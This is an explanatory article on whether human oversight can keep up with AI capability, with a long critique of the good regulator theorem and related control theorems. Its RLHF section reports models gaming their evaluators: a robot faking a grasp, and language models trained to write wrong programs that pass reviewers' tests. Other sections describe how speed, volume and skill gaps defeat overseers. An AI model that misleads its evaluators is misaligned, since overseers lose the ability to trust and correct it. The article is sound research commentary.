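# Whether human oversight can keep pace with growth in AI capability

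## What is oversight, and why might it fall behind?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people watch what an AI system does, judge whether it is acceptable, and correct or stop the system when it is not. Engineers and psychologists worked for decades on how to supervise machines in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act now requires human oversight of AI systems in high-risk uses. Companies that build AI systems also depend on human judgement to train them.

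Oversight may fall behind because AI systems improve much faster than the people who watch them. Many researchers treat this as a practical problem to solve with better tools and methods. A more pessimistic argument, which relies on a 1970 theorem about controllers, is that oversight of a sufficiently capable system must fail.

### Observing, judging and correcting

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. They model it as a loop in which overseers monitor, assess the risk, decide what to do, intervene, and go back to monitoring. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, divide the loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention, and note that in work on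 management control, much the same parts are called a detector, an assessor and an effector. In all these accounts, oversight means observing what a system does, judging it, and being able to correct it. An overseer is the person, tool or group that judges what an AI system does and can correct or stop it.

Suppose a finance director reviews a tax return prepared by a specialist accountant. The director observes by reading the return and its supporting schedules. To judge it, the director compares it with last year's figures, asks why one deduction has tripled, and decides whether the answer makes sense. To correct it, the director can send the return back or pay a second accountant to check it. This review can be useful even though the director could not have prepared the return, but it can fail at any of these steps. The director may see only a one-page summary, may read everything but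 not know the tax rules well enough to judge it, or may find the mistake after the filing date, when little can be done about it.

Suppose a software engineer asks a coding agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself, to add a payment feature to a website. An hour later the agent returns four thousand changed lines spread over sixty files. The engineer can read the changes and the log of commands, run tests, and judge whether the code does what was asked and nothing else. If it doesn't, the engineer can reject it or cut off the agent's access. Such work is now ordinary. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from the AI companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. But unlike the director's accountant, the agent has no licence to lose, and the engineer can't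 use long experience of people to guess at its habits and motives.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on the different roles people play in running AI systems, counts a person as a human overseer only if they are systematically prepared to monitor the system and in a position to intervene. Just pressing an "approve" button is not enough. Several people can share oversight. In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist overrides an AI tool's false reading of one patient's scan, a safety officer looks for patterns across many patients, and a clinical lead can suspend the tool.

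### How a system can outrun its overseer

The simplest way oversight can fall behind is by being too slow. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) considers having a person check a learning system's risky actions before it takes them, but notes that the system might need to act too fast for people to judge, or might take too many actions for checking to be practical. Speed mostly undermines correction, because an overseer can understand that an action was harmful but learn of it too late to prevent it.

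Agents can make too many decisions for a person to observe them all. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) therefore describes the overseer's task as allocating attention, which means choosing which agents to scrutinise and which behaviour to interrupt. Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to overwhelm human reviewers long before AI output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. A reviewer who reads a random 5% of an agent's changes will get a fair estimate of how often it makes common mistakes, but will have only a one-in-twenty chance of reading a single dangerous change among a thousand.

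More reviewers and more hours would ease both of those problems, but they help less when an overseer lacks the relevant knowledge. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a technical introduction, describes people who rate a model's correct or even insightful answer very poorly because they cannot fully understand it. An overseer can also approve a wrong answer because it sounds expert.

A single output can also be hard to judge, even for an overseer who knows the field. A mathematician may know every concept in a three-hundred-page proof and still need months to find a gap in it. An economist can fully understand a proposed reform but be unable to check its effects for ten years.

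The capability gap, which is the difference in ability between an AI system and its overseer, is only part of why oversight might fall behind. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) models oversight as a game between two players of unequal capability and estimates the chance of successful oversight from the capability of each. An overseer's lack of knowledge is a capability gap almost by definition, and hard-to-judge outputs become more common as the gap widens. But speed and volume can overwhelm an overseer even without a gap in skill, since a thousand copies of a mediocre programmer would write more code than one excellent reviewer could check.

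### Oversight during training

People also oversee AI systems before anyone uses them. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward, and for many tasks nobody can write down a formula for the reward. People can often recognise a good result when they see one, though, and RLHF turns that into a training signal:

1. The model produces two outputs for the same task.
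2. A person picks the better one.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which outputs people will pick.
4. They then adjust the first model so that its outputs score highly with the reward model.

Developers use a reward model because human attention is scarce. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used one to train software to play Atari games and move simulated robots. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the software's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach some complex new behaviours. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model being trained close to its starting point. *Deep Learning for Physicists* explains that without this penalty, the model can drift into nonsense that the reward model scores highly.

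This procedure depends entirely on the person's choice in step 2. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes the shared assumption that human judgements, suitably combined, give a valid signal. It cites a review which found that most major RLHF papers do not report how much their human raters agreed. In an early failure described in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its manipulator between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The evaluators approved, so the training reinforced the trick. OpenAI fixed this case by adding visual cues to the picture.

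*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the same effect with language models. In one experiment, students with Python programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program was correct, and could write their own tests. The researchers had noticed that such evaluators mostly rely on a few simple tests, so they trained the model by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests available. After training, the share of programs the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share of correct programs barely changed. The students accepted 29.6% of wrong programs before the model's training and 47.9% afterwards. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness does not explain the extra errors. Those programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the students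 wrote.

Nobody had tried to make the model misleading. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. These models were small by 2026 standards and the evaluators had limited time, so the percentages probably do not carry over to current systems. The mechanism seems more general. Training in effect searches for whatever the overseer approves, including errors the overseer misses. Missing an error in everyday use lets one bad output through, but repeatedly missing the same kind of error during training rewards it, so the model produces more of it.

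### Where "scalable oversight" comes from

Amodei and colleagues introduced the phrase "scalable oversight" in their 2016 list of practical safety problems, and used it more narrowly than most people do today. Their running example was an office-cleaning robot whose reward would ideally depend on how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. No one can spend hours on every training example, so the robot has to learn from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. It could then score well by sweeping the mess under a rug, even though its true reward would be low. One remedy they discussed was to give the robot its true reward on only a small fraction of attempts and have it learn which of the quicker signals predict that reward.

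The user in this story can tell a clean office from a dirty one, but checking takes too much time. By 2022 the emphasis had moved to the system's capability. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most skills relevant to the task. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists both difficulties, the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of the behaviour that people have to evaluate. The term now more commonly refers to the proposed solutions, which are methods meant to keep supervision reliable when the system is more capable than its supervisor.

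### The argument that oversight must fail

If the problem were only cost, cheaper evaluation would solve it. The pessimistic argument is that no method can. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, put it in nearly one sentence: "people can't model superintelligent systems, which Ashby showed is necessary for successful control." Ashby is W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Spelled out, the argument runs:

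1. A good controller must model what it controls.
2. People cannot model a system more capable than themselves.
3. So people cannot control such a system.

The good regulator theorem, which Ashby published with Roger Conant in 1970, supports the claim that a good controller needs a model. How strongly it does so depends on its assumptions and on how it defines "good" and "model". *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), for instance, notes that the theorem concerns optimal control, and that control can be good enough without being optimal.

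No one has proved that people cannot model a more capable system, and whether they can depends on what counts as a model. A finance director who cannot reproduce an accountant's reasoning line by line may still know quite well that the accountant is careful with payroll and optimistic about deductions. That knowledge is a kind of model. Whether people can know enough about an advanced AI system in this way is an empirical question.

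The conclusion follows only if "model" means the same thing in the theorem as in the claim about human limits, and if the "control" that people would lose is the kind the theorem covers.

Yampolskiy considers the extreme case of complete control, with 100% certainty, over a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) applies the same body of theory to today's AI agents in large companies. It cites both the good regulator theorem and Ashby's law of requisite variety, which says roughly that a controller needs as many distinct responses as there are disturbances to counter. It concludes that *unaided* human oversight "fails structurally", and proposes adding tools that increase the variety each person can handle until it matches the variety of the agents' behaviour. The mathematics alone therefore does not settle whether to give up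 on oversight or build better tools for it.

### Entropy and mutual information

The theorems measure control in bits, which takes two definitions. Entropy is a measure of how spread out a random quantity is. If a quantity X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where the sum runs over all values that can occur. A fair coin has two outcomes of probability ½, so its entropy is 1 bit. A coin with heads on both sides has entropy 0, because its outcome is certain. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time falls in between, at about 0.47 bits. A fair die has six equally likely outcomes and an entropy of log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. For a given number of outcomes, entropy is highest when all of them are equally likely. Low entropy in the outcome is what the good regulator theorem means by good control: the controller has made the result predictable.

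Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one quantity tells you about another. It equals the entropy of X minus the entropy that remains, on average, once you know Y:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Suppose someone rolls a fair die out of sight. The result has an entropy of log₂ 6, about 2.58 bits. If they tell you only whether it is odd or even, three equally likely numbers remain, and the entropy falls to log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. The mutual information between the hint and the result is the difference, 1 bit. If they instead tell you the result of an unrelated coin toss, the entropy stays at 2.58 bits, so the mutual information is zero.

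An unreliable report carries less information. If a friend watches a fair coin land and misreports the result one time in ten, you still have 0.47 bits of uncertainty after hearing the report, so it carries only 0.53 bits about the coin. Mutual information also cannot exceed the entropy of either quantity, so a reviewer who can only answer "accept" or "reject" conveys at most one bit per review, however long the work is.

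Bits measure how many possibilities can be told apart, regardless of how much depends on the difference. Amodei and colleagues give the example of an agent that can choose whether to press a button that cuts power to a million houses. The choice has at most one bit of mutual information with the state of the world, the same as a coin toss.

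## What does the good regulator theorem prove?

By 1970 engineers often built a model of a system before trying to control it, but treated this as one option among several. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that a model was necessary. A proof would reassure someone designing traffic control for an airport that time spent on a model was not wasted. Scientists would also know to look for a model in the brain, since the brain regulates an animal's dealings with its surroundings. Conant and Ashby concluded that the brain "must" model its environment and that this was no longer open to question.

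The Santa Fe Institute included the paper in a volume of foundational papers in complexity science, where Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity* connects it to modern work on complex systems. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, reported over 1,700 citations. The proof takes about a page and is mathematically sound, but it establishes much less than the paper's title suggests.

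### Regulators, states and outcomes

One of Conant and Ashby's examples is a hunter shooting at a flying pheasant. The bird comes at a different angle each time, the wind changes, and the hunter has to respond to all of this so that the shot hits. The theorem reduces such situations to three quantities:

- S is the state of the regulated system, such as the path of the bird.
- R is the regulator's action, such as where the hunter aims.
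- Z is the outcome, such as a hit or a miss.

A fixed rule, written ψ, gives one outcome for every pair of action and state, so Z = ψ(R, S). Each state s occurs with a fixed probability p(s). The regulator observes the state and then acts, perhaps with some randomness, so a list of the probabilities p(r|s) of taking action r in state s describes it completely. One regulator might always aim high when the bird is far away, while another might toss a coin between aiming high and aiming low. Together with p(s) and ψ, the list determines how likely each outcome is:

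p(z) = Σ p(s) p(r|s)

where the sum runs over all pairs of r and s that lead to z.

Conant and Ashby define success as minimizing the entropy of the outcome, H(Z). They also considered judging a regulator by whether the outcome always falls within a set of good outcomes, or by whether its typical deviation on some numerical scale is small enough. They preferred entropy because it also works for outcomes that people can classify but not measure, like the species of fish in a trawler's net. They call a regulator optimal if no other regulator could achieve a lower H(Z) for the same p(s) and ψ, even if its H(Z) is above zero.

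### The proof

The proof rests on one property of entropy: moving probability from one outcome to another that is at least as likely lowers the entropy. Take two outcomes with probabilities a and b, where a is at least as large as b, and call their total m. If only these two probabilities change, the part of the entropy that changes is

f(a) = −a log₂ a − (m − a) log₂(m − a)

Its slope is log₂((m − a)/a), which is negative once a is more than half of m. So the entropy falls as a increases and b decreases by the same amount.

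Conant and Ashby use this to prove the lemma that all the actions an optimal regulator uses in a given state lead to the same outcome. Suppose instead that in some state s that actually occurs, an optimal regulator sometimes takes action r₁, which leads to z₁, and sometimes r₂, which leads to a different outcome z₂, where z₁ is overall at least as likely as z₂. Replacing r₂ with r₁ whenever the state is s would move p(s) × p(r₂|s) of probability from z₂ to z₁ and leave every other outcome as likely as before, so the entropy would fall. This is impossible, because an optimal regulator already has the lowest possible entropy.

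The theorem follows in one more step. It states that the action of the simplest optimal regulator is a function of the state. Take any optimal regulator, pick one of the actions it uses in each state, and have it take that action every time. By the lemma, the discarded actions led to the same outcome anyway, so every outcome is as likely as before and the regulator is still optimal. What remains is a rule h that assigns exactly one action to each state:

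R = h(S)

"Simplest" here means free of randomness. In terms of entropy, H(R|S) = 0: once you know the state, you know the action.

### A worked example

Let S be 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, let R also be 0, 1 or 2, and let Z = S + R modulo 3, which means the remainder after dividing S + R by 3. Here are three possible regulators:

| Regulator | When S = 0 | When S = 1 | When S = 2 | Entropy of Z |
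|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always R = 0 | Z = 0 | Z = 1 | Z = 2 | 1.585 bits |
| R = −S (modulo 3) | R = 0, Z = 0 | R = 2, Z = 0 | R = 1, Z = 0 | 0 bits |
| As above, but a coin toss when S = 0 | R = 0 or 1, Z = 0 or 1 | R = 2, Z = 0 | R = 1, Z = 0 | 0.65 bits |

The fixed action does not reduce the variation in Z at all, because Z varies exactly as much as S does. The second regulator cancels the state perfectly, so Z is always 0. The third gets Z = 1 in half of the cases where S = 0, which is one case in six overall, and Z = 0 in the other five. A 5/6 to 1/6 split has an entropy of 0.65 bits. Since Z = 0 is the more likely outcome, the third regulator can lower the entropy by never choosing R = 1 when S = 0, which makes it the same as the second.

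With three states and three possible actions, there are 27 functions from states to actions. Conant and Ashby point out that a designer looking for the best regulator only has to search these functions, not the infinitely many regulators that involve chance. Three of the 27 are perfect regulators, because R = 1 − S also holds the outcome constant, at 1, and R = 2 − S holds it at 2. The original proof assumed for convenience that all optimal regulators give the same distribution of outcomes, which is false even in this example. Harwood (2025), in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, found the assumption unnecessary, and the proof above doesn't use it.

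The second regulator looks something like a model. It takes a different action in each state, so someone who saw only its actions could work out every state. The mutual information between R and S is 1.585 bits, the full entropy of S.

### A "model" that ignores the system

Replacing the plus sign with a multiplication sign gives Z = S × R modulo 3. If the regulator always takes R = 0, the outcome is always 0 and its entropy is zero. This regulator is optimal, has no randomness, and doesn't need to observe the state. Its action is still a function of the state, since a function may assign the same value to every input. By Conant and Ashby's definition it is therefore a model of the system, even though the mutual information between its action and the state is zero.

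Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, gives a more everyday example. A golfer putts on ground sloped so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. Fixing the putter at 63 degrees is then optimal regulation, and the angle is trivially a function of where the hole is. But you can't work out where the hole is from the angle, and Thobani argues that the angle isn't a model in any interesting sense.

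Conant and Ashby knew that they were choosing a definition of "model". They moved in small steps from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, which is plainly a model, through a relief map of Switzerland with exaggerated mountains, to a subway map that gets only the connections right, and found no natural point at which things stop being models. They found mathematical definitions of "isomorphism" just as varied, and conceded that one could make "practically any assertion one likes" and then adjust the definitions until it was true. They chose to count a regulator as a model if its actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping h". Their abstract calls this relation isomorphic, although h can send every state to the same action and an isomorphism normally pairs things one to one, losing no information.

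The definition is also too broad for regulators that do respond to the state. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a regulator that simply copies its input would count as a model of even a very complex system. He calls the original paper's title and summary "the most misleading" he has seen on a mathematics paper. As Harwood notes, the theorem concerns only which action goes with which state and implies nothing about the regulator's internal workings, so the regulator could be a lookup table.

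People cite the theorem in support of a much richer kind of model. Thobani notes that some psychologists cite it as proof that the brain needs internal representations to form expectations and imagine possible futures. For Thobani, a model must make predictions that represent parts of the system and that an agent can use to guide its behaviour. The 1970 proof does not show that a regulator needs a model of that kind.

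### Which regulators count as good

Even with this weak definition of "model", the word "every" in the title is wrong. In the multiplication example, any action gives Z = 0 when S = 0. A regulator could toss a coin between R = 0 and R = 1 in that state, take R = 0 in the others, and still hold the outcome at 0. It would be as successful as the regulator that always takes R = 0, but its action would not be a function of the state.

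Conant and Ashby acknowledged such cases in a comment after the proof, writing that optimal regulators which are not models are all "unnecessarily complex". This changes the claim by making simplicity part of what "good" means. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) conclude that Conant and Ashby's paper "doesn't strictly succeed, even in its own terms", since it shows only that some good regulators are models. They credit two earlier blog posts with noticing this, one by the mathematician John Baez in 2016 and the other by Wentworth.

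An engineer may not want simplicity in this sense either. Thobani observes that a regulator with no randomness could take more work to build than a slightly noisy one. Real components are noisy, and removing harmless noise costs money.

A more serious problem is that an outcome with low entropy is predictable but can still be bad. Harwood takes an example from Daniel Scholten, who wrote a primer on the theorem. A thermostat holds a room at 350°F with near certainty. The entropy of the room's temperature is almost zero, so the thermostat passes Conant and Ashby's test, although it would kill anyone in the room.

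A regulator can also succeed completely without minimising entropy. In the earlier example, where Z = S + R modulo 3, if outcomes 0 and 1 are both fine but outcome 2 is a disaster, the rule R = 2 − S has zero entropy and produces the disaster every time. A regulator that sets R = 1 when S = 2 and R = 0 otherwise never fails, because its outcomes are 0, 1 and 0 in the three states. Its entropy is 0.918 bits, which is far from optimal by the 1970 definition. This regulator only has to detect whether S is 2.

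Conant and Ashby may have thought of the target as a separate choice. Thobani credits a reviewer with suggesting that they saw keeping the outcome within a narrow range as the hard part, and the location of that range as a matter of preference. This view fits many engineering problems, in which a dial sets the target and the difficulty is holding it. It fits less well where many outcomes are acceptable and the regulator's job is to avoid a few terrible ones.

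### What the regulator can see

The probabilities p(r|s) let the regulator respond differently to every state, which implicitly assumes that it can tell all the states apart. In Harwood's example, the system's state is a string of ten bits. If the regulator can read only the first five, the original theorem doesn't apply.

This assumption weakens the theorem as an argument for models. People usually build a model because they can't see everything that matters and have to infer the rest. A doctor who could directly observe every process in a patient's body would have much less need for a theory of what the symptoms mean. Conant and Ashby assume that the regulator already has the full state, so it too has much less need for a model.

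Wentworth points out that Conant and Ashby first describe a regulator that gets its information from the disturbances, but their proof assumes one that observes the state itself. He shows that the proof still works if the regulator can work out the state exactly from its input. Suppose instead that, in the example with Z = S + R modulo 3, the regulator can tell only whether S is 0. It must then take the same action for S = 1 and S = 2, which always lead to different outcomes, so the lowest entropy it can reach is 0.918 bits. It can still avoid outcome 2 every time by taking R = 0 when S = 0 and R = 2 otherwise.

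The set-up also assumes that the state and action together determine the outcome, and that the probabilities of the states are fixed. Conant and Ashby relax the second assumption slightly, noting that if the probabilities change slowly, the best mapping changes with them and the regulator has to keep up. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) credits their paper with inspiring many researchers, but describes its premises as "highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings". Full knowledge of the state is probably the least realistic premise.

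### Control by cause and control by error

*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of the idea that computation is enough for consciousness, accepts the theorem as proof that regulation requires an internal model, and gives the thermostat as its example. But an ordinary thermostat fits the theorem badly because it measures the room's temperature, which is the outcome Z, rather than the weather, the open window or the number of people in the room. In the comments under Harwood's explanation, Richard Kennaway argued that practically all real control systems fall outside the theorem because they sense the variable they control.

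Harwood replied that one can treat a feedback loop as a series of moments, where the current temperature is the state the thermostat responds to and the temperature a moment later is the outcome. Kennaway was not persuaded. Even if that picture is fair, a gust of cold air can arrive between moments, so the thermostat still doesn't respond to everything that will determine the outcome.

Conant and Ashby distinguish control by cause from control by error. A cause-controlled regulator gets information directly from whatever disturbs the system, while an error-controlled regulator responds only after the disturbance has begun to affect the system. The distinction comes from Conant's *The Information Transfer Required in Regulatory Processes* (1969), which describes error-controlled regulators as exploiting constraints in the sequence of disturbances. A thermostat works, for instance, because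 a draught that cooled the room a minute ago is probably still blowing.

Conant and Ashby illustrate the difference with a cow. When its blood temperature falls, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. This is control by error, because the blood has to cool before the centre responds. But they report that if you drive ice-cold air past a cow with a sensitive temperature recorder in its brain, the temperature rises without falling first. The skin senses the cold and the nervous system acts before the blood can cool, so the error-controlled reflex serves only as a reserve.

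Modern physiology supports the distinction. *Temperature modulates PVN pre-sympathetic neurones via transient receptor potential ion channels* describes body temperature control as a mixture of feedback responses, which begin after core temperature has changed, and feed-forward responses, which begin before. Animals can even learn to respond before an expected temperature change, according to *Understanding negative feedback and classical conditioning of autonomic responses in physiological regulation*.

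Conant and Ashby call control by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because it can never reduce the entropy of the outcome to zero. An error-controlled regulator learns about a disturbance only from the resulting deviation in the outcome, so if it held the outcome perfectly still, it would have nothing left to respond to. A cause-controlled regulator can in principle be perfect. The rest of the paper is mainly about control by cause, though Conant and Ashby say the theorem applies to both.

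But control by error is inferior only if the standard is perfection, and it has the large practical advantage of needing much less information. Kennaway lists what a heating controller would need to know if it worked from causes alone: the temperature outside, how well the walls conduct heat, the power of the heater, the heat from people and pets, the temperature of the neighbouring rooms, and any other factors the designer had overlooked. A thermostat needs none of this to hold the room close to the chosen temperature, though the room always gets slightly too cold before the heating comes on.

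Whether controlling by error is acceptable depends on how much damage the first error does. An engineer who withdraws a coding agent's update after customers report a fault is controlling by error, and needs to know very little about why the agent wrote what it did. This works if the fault is a misaligned button, but if the update would delete a database that has no backup, the engineer has to find the problem in the agent's changes before they run.

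### What survives the objections

If a regulator can see the whole state, and the state and its action together determine the outcome, then it never needs randomness to make the outcome as predictable as possible. Every optimal regulator makes the outcome a function of the state, and at least one also makes its own action a function of the state. Wentworth says that a noise-free optimal regulator behaves *as if* it first worked out the state and then chose an action on that basis, though the result doesn't show that it does so internally.

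The examples also support a more modest version of the title's idea, that a successful regulator must have some way of telling two states apart when they need different actions. Holding the outcome constant requires a different action in each of the three states when Z = S + R modulo 3, but requires no knowledge of the state when Z = S × R modulo 3. How much a regulator needs to know therefore depends on the task, including which outcomes are acceptable and whether a single action is safe in many states.

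The 1970 theorem alone can't establish the first premise of the argument that oversight must fail. Its "model" is just a function from states to actions, which is much less than the kind of model that people might be unable to form. Wentworth has since proved theorems with stronger notions of a model and different assumptions about the controller, and so have Virgo and colleagues.

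## When must a controller contain a model?

A controller can satisfy the good regulator theorem without containing anything that most people would call a model, partly because it has only one task and can see the whole system. Later theorems cover controllers that must remember information, achieve many different goals, or cancel a disturbance exactly. Some of these requirements force the controller to hold detailed information about the system.

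The theorems also define "model" in different ways. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the meaning of "world model" surprisingly ambiguous, and notes that even a plain rule for choosing actions can be viewed as implicitly containing one.

### Storing information for an unknown decision

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth changes the regulator's goal from low entropy to high expected utility, which is the average score of the outcome when each possible outcome is scored by how good it is. This makes it easier to deal with a regulator that can't see everything. Entropy depends on how all the outcomes are spread, so the best response to one observation can depend on the responses to others. With expected utility, the regulator can choose its best response to each observation separately, and the observation matters only through the posterior, which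 is the probability distribution over states given that observation.

An optimal regulator still doesn't have to work out the posterior, because a lookup table from observations to actions would work just as well. In his main result, Wentworth therefore gives the regulator a memory. The regulator receives a first observation, X, and stores only a summary of it. Later it receives a second input, Y, which specifies the decision it faces, and it must choose an action using only the summary and Y.

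Suppose a blood test has four equally likely results, A, B, C and D. The probability that the patient is infected is 10% after A or B, 40% after C and 80% after D. The laboratory sends a short code to a doctor, who decides the next day whether to treat. If the doctor has a harsh drug, treatment is worthwhile only when the probability of infection is above 60%. If the doctor has a mild drug, it is worthwhile above 25%.

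If the laboratory knows that the doctor will have the harsh drug, the code only has to show whether the result was D, which takes 0.81 bits on average. If the doctor might have either drug, the code must distinguish three cases: A or B, C, and D. That takes 1.5 bits on average, compared with 2 bits for the full result. The code doesn't need to distinguish A from B, because they give the same probability of infection and so lead to the same decision with either drug. The smallest code that always allows the best decision with either drug therefore carries only the probability of infection.

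The general proof has the same two halves. If two observations give the same posterior, they pose the same problem for every Y, so the same strategy is best for both. Storing the difference between them would waste space. If two observations give different posteriors, and some Y exists for which the best action differs, the regulator needs different summaries, because it has nothing else to tell the two cases apart. So for any two observations x and x′:

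summary(x) = summary(x′) exactly when P(S|x) = P(S|x′)

The summary is then equivalent to the posterior, though the regulator can encode it in any way. The second half of the proof needs what Wentworth calls a "sufficiently rich set of games", meaning that for every pair of different posteriors, at least one possible Y must require different actions. The harsh drug alone does not meet this condition, because the doctor never needs to distinguish 10% from 40% when deciding whether to give it.

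This result is much stronger than Conant and Ashby's because it concerns what the regulator stores, not just how its actions correspond to states. But it depends on each of its conditions. If storage were free, the laboratory could forward the raw result and never calculate a probability. If the doctor's decisions only had to be nearly optimal, the code could treat 39% and 41% as the same. The summary contains only what the first observation revealed. If the test were useless, every result would leave the same posterior, so the laboratory would have nothing to send.

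### Achieving many goals

Wentworth's regulator needs a detailed summary because it doesn't know which decision it will face. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that can pursue many goals, without assuming a need to save storage.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current one. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′|s,a), and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The "world model" is a set of estimates of the probabilities P(s′|s,a), which is enough to simulate the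 environment.

Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can set the agent goals and watch its choices can work out these probabilities. Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a cup with probability 0.3 on each attempt. An outsider asks the robot to make ten attempts and lets it choose between two goals, succeeding at most r times or succeeding more than r times. The robot's first action shows which goal it has chosen. When r is 2, "more than two" has a 62% chance of being met. When r is 3, "at most three" has a 65% chance. A robot that maximises its chances will therefore switch goals between r = 2 and r = 3, and from this the outsider can infer that the gripper works about three times in ten. Goals that involve more attempts give a more precise estimate.

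The same method works for every transition, and the error of the estimate P̂ is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate and the true probability is 0.3, the error can be up to 0.34 for sequences of five subgoals, which leaves almost no information, but only up to 0.07 for sequences of 101. Long-term competence therefore requires a more accurate model. However, a very capable agent's behaviour may still reveal little about rare events such as accidents. With the same 101 subgoals, the error for a transition that happens one time in a thousand could be almost 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself.

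The requirement does not apply to agents that optimize only for the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover any useful bound on the transition probabilities from such an agent, even an optimal one. The agent must identify the action most likely to work, but it does not have to estimate how likely that is.

An experiment tested agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the length of the goals the agents could handle well on average. This suggests that the result doesn't require agents to be competent at every goal, although the environment was tiny.

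Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that only had to do half as well as possible could toss a coin for every either-or choice, which would reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. The paper also extends the theorem to agents that can't see the state. Oddly, this means that even an agent whose observations are all identical must encode the transition probabilities in its choices.

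This happens because the goals refer to the hidden states, so the agent has to bet correctly on events it will never observe. If the goals referred only to observations, the agent would not need to know the underlying world. Cifuentes adds that the theorem might also fail if slow success counted for less than fast success, since it relies on agents that can wander at random with no time limit.

Richens and colleagues locate the model in the agent's policy, the whole pattern of its choices across situations and goals. They don't show that the agent consults a model when it acts, and an enormous lookup table with the right entries would satisfy their theorem. But unlike the "model" in the 1970 theorem, theirs can't be trivial, because it contains enough information to predict what the environment will do.

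### Cancelling a disturbance exactly

The internal model principle applies even to a controller with a single task, provided it performs that task perfectly. Francis and Wonham established the principle for linear systems in 1976. In their terms, the plant is the system under control, and the exosystem is the outside process that generates disturbances or a moving target.

Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, gives two versions of the principle. In the first, a controller that works from the error and regulates perfectly must contain a model of the exosystem. In the second, a controller that regulates perfectly, even when the system's parameters shift, must both work from the error and contain such a model.

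Heating a draughty room shows what this means. Let e be the room's temperature minus the target, and u the heat that the controller calls for. The room loses a tenth of any excess warmth each minute, and a steady draught removes one more degree:

e(t+1) = 0.9 e(t) + u(t) − 1

Here is where three controllers settle, first with a normal heater and then with a worn one that delivers half the heat requested:

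| Controller | Final error, normal heater | Final error, worn heater |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed setting: u = 1 | 0°C | −5°C |
| Proportional: u = −0.4e | −2°C | −3.3°C |
| Proportional with integral: u = −0.4e + m, where m(t+1) = m(t) − 0.1e(t) | 0°C | 0°C |

The fixed setting works only while the designer's figures for the heater and the draught are exactly right. The proportional controller supplies heat only when the room is too cold, so it can never quite reach the target. The last controller has a memory, m, which grows while the room is too cold. This is called integral control because m adds up past errors. The system can settle only where the error is zero, since otherwise m would keep changing. The value of m settles at 1 with the normal heater and at 2 with the worn one.

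The memory is the internal model. A constant disturbance d follows the rule d(t+1) = d(t), and when the error is zero, the memory follows the same rule, m(t+1) = m(t). The controller therefore copies the process that generates the disturbance, not the whole plant. It does not represent how fast the room loses heat or how strong the heater is. The designer must choose values that make the temperature settle, but many values besides 0.4 and 0.1 would work.

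If the draught rose and fell in a smooth daily wave, this controller would always lag a little behind. To cancel the draught exactly, it would need an oscillator with a 24-hour period. Even with no error, it would still have to counter the draught at every moment, so its own state would have to change in step with the draught.

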